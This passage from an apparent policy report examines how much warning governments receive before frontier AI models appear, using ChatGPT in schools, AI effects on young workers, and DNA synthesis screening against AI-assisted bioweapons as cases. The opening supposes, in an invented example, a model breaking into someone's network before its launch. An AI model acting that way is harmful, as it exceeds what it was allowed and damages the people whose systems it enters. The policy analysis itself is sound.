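In the earlier formula, R ≤ L + D, the delay D is negative if the trouble comes before the launch. As an invented example, suppose a company gives notice three months before a planned launch, but the model broke into someone's network four months before it. Then L + D = 3 − 4 = −1, and the warning arrives a month after the break-in. If the company had given notice when its staff first began to use the model, say five months before the launch, the agency would have had one month before the break-in. If a model never launches, L and D can't be measured separately, but their sum is still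 the time between the warning and the trouble.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, took this to be a delay to a release. The Associated Press story makes clear that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January so that it could strengthen security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. The model did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no test results to share, though it could have told a government that it planned to train one and perhaps what it expected.

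The essay also described delays to models that already existed, and these delays matter more for notice. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, and it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the postponed releases from the postponed training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release new versions of its Mythos and Fable models that autumn.

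During such a pause, a government can have as much lead time as the company is willing to give it. The longest lead times, counted from when each developer first had something specific to report, are as follows.

| Case | Already public | Known only to the developer | Longest lead time possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the feedback method | That a free chatbot was coming, and when | About two weeks |
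| Claude, first version | Little | A finished chatbot of unusual ability | About six months |
| GPT-4 | That OpenAI would probably release it in 2023 | What it could do, in growing detail | About seven months |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek's earlier models, including V3; OpenAI's o1 | R1's results | None from American developers; unknown from DeepSeek |
| Models held back in late 2026 | That they existed, and some of their mathematics | Most test results and failures of control | Open-ended, with no launch date |
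| Anthropic's next model | That training would start in January 2027 at the earliest | Plans and forecasts | No launch date, and no test results before training |

Nearly every figure in the last column depends on the developer's own account of when it finished or decided something. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, criticizes Anthropic on this point, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. An official who read the prospectus would have known about the delay five weeks before the essay.

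Outsiders can check somewhat more than that post acknowledges. Anthropic has given staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and from two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators like these could tell a government whether a company's account of its unreleased models is accurate, if their agreements let them talk to officials.

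Amodei proposes that the launch should no longer be the main trigger for reporting. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of his essay, sets out his principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it, when they begin to use it internally, and before general release. Licensed testers or government agencies would examine the model, and the authorities could block its training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible authority could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

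Unlike a duty to report, the waiting period would guarantee a government a minimum time to respond to the danger that AI improves itself faster than people can follow. An agency that heard of a model on the day its training ended, and needed two months to examine it, would finish before the company could use the model to improve AI, whereas the 14 days would be too short for that examination.

If such rules had existed in 2022, OpenAI would have assessed GPT-4's risks before training it, when, according to Pachocki, nobody could have predicted its abilities, and again when staff began to use it. The second assessment would have been the useful one, and it could have come months before the launch. The rules would have helped much less with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's customers were already using the models behind it.

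## Schools: what more time would have changed

ChatGPT reached schools almost at once because students had a reason to try it on their homework. Schools are a useful test of whether earlier notice would have helped, because their responses are dated and researchers had been warning about machine-written essays for at least a year before the launch.

### Blocks first, guidance later

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in December 2022 while it assessed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023, 34 days after the launch. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about accuracy. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that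 students could still reach the site on other devices or connections. Schools could request access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix.

By February the department was reconsidering its ban, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). The schools chancellor, David Banks, announced the reversal on 18 May, 169 days after ChatGPT's launch, in his essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He thought the initial caution was justified but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the software could do for students and teachers. His staff had consulted technology companies and the city's own teachers, some of whom were already using AI to plan lessons. On 4 October the district announced an AI policy lab to guide its approach, according to Alyson Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) in Education Week.

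Other authorities responded differently to the same software. Chicago and Philadelphia did not block ChatGPT. Jefferson County in Kentucky said nobody had raised a concern. In Australia, Queensland and Tasmania joined New South Wales in blocking ChatGPT in state schools in late January, while South Australia allowed it, according to Pearlman's *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools* (2023). In The Educator's *How schools can strike the right balance with ChatGPT*, South Australia's education minister said a blanket ban amounted to "burying our heads in the sand". Accounts of Victoria conflict. The Educator reported that Victoria's education department was allowing the chatbot during a review, but SBS's *Amid ChatGPT bans in Australian schools, educators consider risks and benefits* lists Victoria among five states that had blocked it.

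National advice took longer. New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, wrote to schools on 14 February. England's exam boards issued guidance on 28 March, and the Department for Education published its statement, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), the next day. The department told schools that they "may wish to review" their homework policies, according to Booth and Walker's *ChatGPT*. In the United States, where states and districts run the schools, the federal Department of Education published a report on AI and teaching in May. Australia's education ministers made the subject a national priority in February, as Education Review reported, and approved a framework in October, according to the Australian Department of Education's *The Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2023).

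| Response | Date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles blocks ChatGPT | December 2022 | 31 or fewer |
| New York City confirms its block | 3 January 2023 | 34 |
| Three Australian states have blocks | By 27 January 2023 | 58 or fewer |
| New Zealand's exam authority advises schools | 14 February 2023 | 76 |
| England's Department for Education states its position | 29 March 2023 | 119 |
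| US Department of Education publishes a report | May 2023 | 152 to 182 |
| New York City reverses course | 18 May 2023 | 169 |
| Australian ministers approve a framework | 5 October 2023 | 309 |
| Australia publishes the framework | 1 December 2023 | 366 |

The blocks were quick but hardly effective, since students write most of their essays at home. If response time is counted until teachers had usable advice, it was between about eleven weeks and a year.

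### What educators had read before November 2022

In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, a guide for policy-makers. In it, Miao and Holmes (2021) warned that the risks of AI had so far "outpaced policy debates". The warning about essays came that November, when the Canadian education researchers Eaton and Mindzak (2021) wrote that universities should worry about plagiarism because software had become so much better at writing. They asked whether a text that was 49 per cent machine-written would still count as original work. The World Economic Forum republished their article, so it reached readers outside Canada.

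On 17 May 2022, Mike Sharples (2022), an educational technologist at Britain's Open University, typed the opening words of an essay criticising the idea of "learning styles" into GPT-3, which OpenAI had by then opened to anyone who signed up. GPT-3 generated the rest, including a made-up study and journal reference. Sharples then used GPT-3 to assess the essay, and the resulting assessment included praise for its use of evidence but no mention that the study was fake. He estimated that each essay cost about one US cent and warned that plagiarism software would not catch them because the text was new. A Twitter thread on the subject drew 43,000 engagements, according to the journal version of his article, published that August (Sharples 2022).

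A week after the blog post, Sharples told a New Zealand journalist that teachers and policy-makers would first say they couldn't change anything, then look for detection software, then turn to supervised exams. He thought a few institutions might rethink assessment. *AI writing has entered a new dimension* (Crawford, 2022) contains the full interview. Sharples did not foresee the blocks, but the rest was a fair forecast. NZQA's letter of February 2023 recommended two detectors but warned that one was not fool-proof.

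No education ministry seems to have answered these warnings with advice on machine-written essays before the launch, though this is hard to prove. Officials were thinking about related subjects. On 25 October 2022, 36 days before ChatGPT appeared, the European Commission issued guidelines for teachers on the ethical use of AI. The announcement, carried by IEU Monitoring (2022), gives examples of how schools could use AI, such as adapting lessons to each learner's ability and planning help for students with special needs. It also mentions the AI Act's strict requirements for systems that score exams. These examples suggest that the Commission thought more about the AI schools would adopt than about the AI students would bring with them.

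Britain had a second near miss on 20 September 2022, when the QAA, which reviews standards in British higher education, updated its guidance on essay mills, businesses that write students' assignments for money. The new edition, *Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education* (2022), made only minor changes, to take account of an English law against the mills. Yet essay mills pose much the same problem as AI-written coursework, because in both cases the student hands in work they didn't write.

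### Why the number of users mattered

Sharples had described what the software could do, with a sample essay and a price, six months before the launch, so schools were surprised mainly by how many people used it. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence in education* (2023), a call for evidence that opened in June, fits this reading. It says generative AI "is not new" but is now easier for the public to use.

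The number of people misusing AI matters more in schools than in most areas where governments worry about it. One student who submits a machine-written essay does very little harm, unlike one person who can use AI to break into computers. Schools had always handled some cheating, for example by asking students to explain their work, but those methods fail when the number of cases grows.

The extra work a chatbot creates for a teacher depends on how many students use it, even if its capability stays the same. Suppose a teacher sets 140 students an essay and holds a ten-minute conversation about each one that seems machine-written. If one student in 50 uses a chatbot, the conversations take about half an hour. An Auckland teacher told RNZ (2024) that about 15 to 20 per cent of students at his school had used AI to cheat before the school made a big change. At that rate, the conversations would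 take between three and a half and nearly five hours per assignment. If half the students used a chatbot, they would take almost twelve hours.

A ministry could have made a rough guess at uptake without OpenAI's help. The QAA's guidance cites a Swansea University estimate that as many as one in seven recent graduates internationally may have paid someone to do an assignment. Anyone who knew that figure, and that AI could write an essay for one cent, might have expected more than one in seven students to be tempted, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

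The model's abilities also came as something of a surprise. A reader who tried to repeat Sharples's experiment in 2022 got text that might just have passed as the work of a fourteen-year-old. Sharples explained that she was using a newer version, which needed instructions, whereas his had simply continued a text. An official who spent an afternoon with GPT-3 could have had the same experience and concluded that the danger was some years off. ChatGPT removed that difficulty. A notice with a few good sample essays would have been more persuasive than a login.

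### A ministry told in August 2022

Suppose an education ministry had learned on 1 August 2022 that a free chatbot able to write school essays would be released on 30 November. OpenAI had apparently not yet decided on the release, so it could not have given this notice. But this scenario favors the case for earlier notice, because the ministry would have known the fact that mattered most, that the tool would be free to everyone.

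Each authority would have had 121 days before the launch. At the pace they later showed, New Zealand's advice would have been ready on 16 October and England's statement on 28 November, two days before the launch. Australia's ministers would have approved their framework in June 2023. The work could have gone faster than this, because officials in England may have spent part of the 119 days they took waiting to see what happened. It could also have gone more slowly, because officials might have felt less urgency without the headlines.

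**Guidance to teachers** would have gained most from more time. In February 2023, NZQA advised teachers to use checkpoints during a project, vary the kinds of assessment, ask for personal reflection and learn how each student normally writes. Much of this was already in its March 2022 handbook for new teachers, which recommended setting milestones, looking at a document's revision history and talking with the student. In a few weeks, an authority could have turned that into two pages on chatbots. Schools in New Zealand and Australia, whose year starts around the end of January, would have had it well before term began. English schools went back in September, so only a very hurried note would have reached them by then, but a note in October would still have arrived before the launch.

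**Coursework and examinations** change much more slowly. New Zealand's schools run about three-quarters of the assessment for the national school qualification themselves, so they have a great deal to redesign. In September 2024 the Ministry of Education said that in 2025, more than two years after launch, it would drop reports from some externally assessed standards, partly because of AI misuse. Legislation is slower still. In September 2018, 45 university heads and sector leaders asked for action against essay mills, including a law, and England's law came in 2022.

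Four extra months can also make no difference, because new rules usually start with a new school year. Australia's framework was approved in October 2023 and went into use from the first term of 2024, according to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*. Approval in June would probably have led to the same starting date. A little more notice brings a measure forward by a year if it would otherwise have just missed the start of a school year, but most other measures would start no sooner.

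Writing **procurement rules** requires little knowledge of students. The Australian Department of Education's *AI framework for schools released* says schools should use AI tools only in ways that protect privacy and "prohibit the sale of student data", and a ministry could have drafted that clause in 2022. But it would have had no effect on how students used ChatGPT in its first months, because they opened their own free accounts and no school had bought anything.

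Even with earlier notice, governments could not have had advice ready on using the tool well. New York's change of course drew on teachers who had tried generative AI in class, such as those at a middle school in Queens where students asked ChatGPT questions and then checked its answers. The Department for Education needed a summer of evidence from schools. As late as April 2023, MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* (2023) said it was far too soon to judge the lasting impact, because the chatbot had not been around for a full semester. A ministry could have run a trial with GPT-3 in a few schools that autumn, but it would have learned more about what students did when a teacher gave them the tool than about what they did at home.

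Coventry University set up a working group in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, to understand AI tools and try them out. Coventry University's *AI and academic conduct* (2023) lists consultation with staff and students from January to June 2023, draft guidance in July and implementation from September. Even with a group already working on the subject, the university needed nine months after the launch to put its guidance in place. This is the nearest thing to a real test of an early warning in education, and the warning did not produce advice before students had the tool. The head start may still have improved the guidance, and a single university proves little about ministries.

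### What the years since have changed

By 2025 ministries had written much of their guidance on AI. England's Department for Education had updated its statement and published product safety expectations for AI tools. Australia reviews its framework every year, and ministers endorsed the first review in June 2025. The European Commission took longer, finishing the revision of its October 2022 guidelines in November 2025 and publishing them as *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026). The Commission's web page of the same title lists reasons for the revision, including a significant increase in AI use in education and new laws such as the AI Act.

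A published framework does not show how many schools follow it or how many teachers have had any training, so these dates measure the readiness of ministries rather than classrooms. Assessment better shows what has reached students, and the gap there remains wide. QAA's *The perfect storm* describes "unprecedented pressure" on British universities' ability to use assessment as evidence of learning, now that every student has free access to tools that write fluently in seconds.

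In April 2025 officials from New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, told members of parliament that AI put the integrity of internal assessment at risk, yet 80 per cent of the credits students earned in 2024 came from internally assessed work, according to RNZ's *Artificial intelligence exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025). By then the authority had been advising schools about chatbots for more than two years. It knew what the software could do and roughly how students were using it, but still relied mainly on the kind of assessment most exposed to chatbots. Four more months in 2022 would probably have given New Zealand's teachers better advice for their first term with ChatGPT, but it is hard to believe they would have changed the 80 per cent figure.

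## Jobs: what more time would have changed

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is harder to see than its effect on homework, which teachers noticed within weeks. Four years after the launch, economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work. A labor ministry that had notice of the launch in 2022 could have estimated which occupations the model would affect, changed its survey questions, adapted training and unemployment support, or required employers to report layoffs caused by AI. It still could not have known how many jobs were at risk or when they might be lost.

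### The exposure study of March 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4, three of its researchers and an academic published an estimate of which American jobs language models could affect. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, worked through 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. For some tasks a chatbot would be enough, and for others someone would first have to build software around the model. If E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks in those two groups, the main measure of exposure is

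β = E1 + ½E2

If a chatbot could speed up two of an occupation's ten equally important tasks directly and four more with extra software, the occupation scores 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4.

On this measure, about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 per cent figure depended heavily on software that did not exist yet. Based on human ratings, the share was only 3 per cent with existing models alone, but up to 49 per cent with the tools that might follow. The study did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and its definition of exposure covers both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

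A ministry could have done this work without hearing from OpenAI. The raters judged tasks against models that the public could already use, including GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Most of them did not know which occupations the activities belonged to, and "GPTs are GPTs" notes some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. A ministry's own specialists might have done better. The exercise probably took well under a year, since an early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and OpenAI had finished training that model only the August before the paper came out.

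Any government could read the paper, and the US government took two steps within seven months of its publication, though no evidence links either step to the paper. The Census Bureau began asking firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the first result, for September 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms said they used AI, according to Employ America, a think tank. Then President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Labor Secretary 180 days to report on how existing programmes, including unemployment insurance, could help workers displaced by AI.

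### Amodei's warning and a new survey question

The best-known warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 28 May 2025. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He was forecasting what employers would do rather than describing an unreleased model, so this was not advance notice in the strict sense. It was also hard to plan for, because a country would have twice as many unemployed workers to support at 20 per cent as at 10, and the rise could come within a year or not until 2030.

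According to Axios, the US government was then saying little about the risk to jobs, for fear of losing ground to China or alarming workers. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work. The Census Bureau already had a more concrete plan, to add detailed AI questions to its business survey. The White House budget office approved it on 29 May, the day after Amodei's warning appeared, on condition that the bureau test the questions first. The timing was a coincidence, since the bureau must have applied well before the warning.

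The Census Bureau took 343 days to get from approval to published results for a change of this kind, not counting the drafting beforehand. Its *Non-Substantive Change Request* puts the end of testing at 20 June 2025. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), firms received the questions from 17 November to 8 February, and the results were available by 7 May 2026.

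In November the bureau also broadened its regular question. It had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out simple tasks like drafting emails, and it now asked about "any business function". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms said yes between December and May. The figure was about 9 per cent in mid-2025 on the old wording, according to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026). Some of that rise is real growth and some comes from the new wording, but we can't tell how much from these two figures alone.

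Earlier notice could have helped, because a broad question is most useful if firms answer it before a new model arrives. The bureau took 172 days from approval to the first questionnaires. If it had won approval at the end of August 2022, just after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and worked at the same pace, firms would have begun answering around 19 February 2023, about three weeks before GPT-4's launch. But ChatGPT would already have been out for almost twelve weeks, so the country would still have had no figures from before its launch.

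### What has happened to young workers

The most widely cited evidence that AI is hurting young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by the β score from the OpenAI paper. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of that gap is missed growth rather than a fall in employment. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

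The gap has widened from 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in government records in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper. Early-career employment fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their figures descriptive rather than causal. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation needs, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

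Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. A study that measures only AI exposure will therefore count the effects of remote work as effects of AI. Considered separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either kind of exposure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When the researchers included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work held, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became too small to distinguish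 from zero.

They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors between 2023 and 2025 than similar firms did. The likely reason is that beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. A Federal Reserve study by other researchers, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, found that remote work could account for as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release.

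This does not rule out AI as a cause. Lambert and Schindler say their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and much of the recent widening in the Stanford gap came later. The Stanford team also found that the gap persists after accounting for remote work.

A third study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026), used the US government's monthly household survey to look for harm to graduates aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. It focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates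 who wanted a job but were not actively searching made the rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

The Stanford figures and this result can both be right. Suppose 1,000 graduates look for work, and 300 of them would normally go into exposed occupations. If those occupations take 19 per cent fewer, 57 graduates must look elsewhere. If 50 of them find something else, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points, which a survey of such a narrow group could easily miss. Some of the 50 may be in worse jobs, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

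Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but so far there is little evidence that it is coming true. Overall US unemployment was about 4.2 per cent in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised it.

### Training, benefits and layoff notices

The right remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is the main problem, Lambert and Schindler expect better management of hybrid teams to solve much of it, whereas AI would require more drastic policies. A ministry that responded to a letter from OpenAI in 2022 by steering young people away from office work might have turned them away from jobs that better supervision could have kept open.

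Training is also slow. Most students who finished a four-year degree in the summer of 2026 began it in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. To change what they studied, a government would have had to warn them by the summer of 2022 and know which subjects to warn them about. Shorter courses need less notice, but the choice of subject is just as uncertain. *GPTs are GPTs* rated programming and writing as the most exposed skills, and science and critical thinking as less exposed, but warned that new model capabilities could change its projections.

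Unemployment insurance and layoff notices both largely miss people who are never hired. The Stanford team found that the gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than from more of them leaving. American unemployment insurance is mostly for people who have lost a job, so a graduate whom nobody hired usually cannot claim it. Since 1989 the federal WARN Act has required most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York State began asking on its version of the form whether automation was a reason. Adding a question to an existing form is much faster than passing a new law. But a firm that only stops recruiting files no notice, and one that does file has reasons to give a misleading answer. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says AI has been a convenient scapegoat for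 firms that wanted to cut staff anyway.

Better measurement was the only option open to a ministry in 2022 that was clearly worth starting early, because it would have been useful whichever explanation turned out to be right.

### Whether usage data would have helped more

A developer's test results show what a model can do, but a labor ministry lacks evidence of which workers use it and whether it does their work or helps them with it. Anthropic publishes some of this evidence in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task, and Amodei told Axios he hoped other companies would do the same. The Stanford team used the index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which it mostly works alongside them. Young people's employment fell mainly in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. The two groups cannot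 be told apart by exposure scores, and remote work does not obviously explain the difference in employment.

Dated usage figures would also help test Deming's objection. If hiring in an occupation fell months before anyone in it used AI much, something else started the fall. If hiring fell as AI use rose in one occupation after another, the evidence that AI was the cause would be stronger.

Usage data would not settle the argument, though. Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers, and Anthropic decides how to classify them. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from those that don't, so comparing the two can mislead. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on AI adoption in workplaces, which a ministry would probably have to assemble by matching developers' records with employers'.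 Matching those records would raise privacy questions that a briefing about test scores does not.

Governments can also survey employers, without any developer's help. At the start of 2025, around 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share did. Most developers could not have forecast uptake that accurately six months ahead. Hiring plans may be less reliable. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August. On average, they expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most of all for beginners. The survey also asked them to imagine needing extra junior staff, and randomly varied whether the work was routine or required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers were significantly less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit for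 the second kind of work. These answers are intentions, and wages, regulation or a better model could change them.

The most useful thing a ministry could have asked OpenAI for in 2022 was therefore monthly counts of how people used the model at work, starting on launch day, rather than a briefing beforehand. This is an inference, and OpenAI might have refused. To separate jobs where AI takes over tasks from jobs where it helps with them, the Stanford team relied mainly on usage figures that Anthropic released in March 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's launch. By then, young workers in exposed jobs had already begun to fall behind.

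## Biosecurity: what more time would have changed

Biosecurity officials have long known one remedy to prepare, whereas a labor ministry warned in 2022 would not have known which to choose. In November 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services first proposed that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. Seventeen years later, the government is still phasing in a version backed by penalties. In this field, a warning about AI could do little more than speed up a measure that officials already wanted.

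### The fear and the defences

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge that few people have, much of it practical. Officials fear that a chatbot could supply some of it to an untrained person, or help a trained one with the parts outside their expertise. Models already appear capable on written tests. In a METR essay (2026), an organiser of a laboratory trial notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

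Whatever someone learns from a chatbot, they still need physical materials, and companies that supply DNA can screen orders for it. Biologists routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company that screens compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. This works whichever chatbot the customer used, but one careless supplier can make everyone else's screening ineffective. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

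Other defences matter once people fall ill. Disease surveillance means watching hospital records and laboratory samples for unusual illness, and stockpiles hold vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. Both take months or years to build, because laboratories need trained staff and manufacturers need contracts. They work equally well against natural epidemics, so a health ministry can justify them without notice from an AI company, though such notice might help it get money from the finance ministry.

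### A box of test tubes at the White House

Early in 2023 Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone do harm with biology. The firm, led by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, spent more than 150 hours on the work, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would lack and asked each at least ten times, since a model's answers vary. That December, Casagrande told a Senate forum that the models often made mistakes or invented things but answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time (Casagrande 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*).

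The team also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that if his team had run the study a year earlier, they would probably have judged the risk low. A report to the government in 2022 might therefore have reassured officials.

He took his findings to the White House in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the black box he carried, which was a little bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that someone could, in principle, have assembled into something that could cause a pandemic, and a chatbot had told him what to put in them. The box was easier for officials to understand than a table of test scores, which few of them can judge.

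Anthropic's Dario Amodei also told a Senate panel on 25 July 2023 that AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing knowledge within two or three years. According to Fox News, he said the company had briefed government officials on this, "all of whom found the results disquieting". The Washington Times (2023) reports that Anthropic had given the UN Security Council a similar warning earlier that month.

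Anthropic had paid for the tests and told the government the results years before the models the company feared most would exist. Strictly, none of this was advance notice, because Anthropic had already released Claude in March and Amodei's forecast concerned models that nobody had built yet.

The government acted within months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the White House science office, OSTP, to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) appeared on 29 April 2024. It would require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that attested to screening. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, this requirement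 would apply from 26 April 2025. The government therefore needed almost 18 months to get from the order to the first obligation on researchers, even with the President's support.

Federal work on nucleic acid screening began before Casagrande's visit with the test tubes. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces voluntary federal guidance back to 2010, and the health department published a revised version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), 17 days before Biden signed the order. Officials had probably been working on that revision since before the visit. Buchanan, who was Biden's AI adviser but now advises Anthropic, recalls in remarks published by AlterNet that biology was something "we were very alert to".

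The order turned existing advice into a condition of funding. A vivid briefing could plausibly have helped with that step, since it needed political will more than technical knowledge. This is an inference from the sequence of events, which would look much the same if Biden's staff had already made up their minds.

### The ninety-day deadline

The duty on researchers had been in effect for nine days when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The two administrations agreed on the aim. The Trump order called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", as quoted by EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, and OSTP had used the same three words in 2024.

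Developers issued warnings throughout this period. Early in 2025, Anthropic told OSTP that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons work, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House*. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it switched on stronger safeguards against helping with such weapons. Anthropic said this was a precaution, as its tests could no longer rule out the danger.

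In June OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" biological capability, the level at which its own rules require extra protection. In July it applied that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, but admitted it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do serious harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefed the administration and that more than 50 government experts came to its San Francisco headquarters that month to discuss biological defence.

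OSTP's 3 August 2025 deadline passed without a new framework, a clear case of a gap between warning and response. Officials had certainly heard the warnings, and they seem to have understood them, since ARI (2026) lists screening among the policies in that July's AI Action Plan.

The most likely explanation is that too few people were left to do the work. Under Biden, the White House built a biosecurity team of up to 30 people, according to former officials who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post in a story carried by the Inquirer. After Trump's return the team shrank, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the RAND Corporation. A White House official did not address the staffing but said the administration had been working for over a year to strengthen a Biden policy it considered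 inadequate. The order's other main task, a new policy on high-risk research, was also late. It was due within 120 days and came out on 20 July 2026, according to Jones Day (2026).

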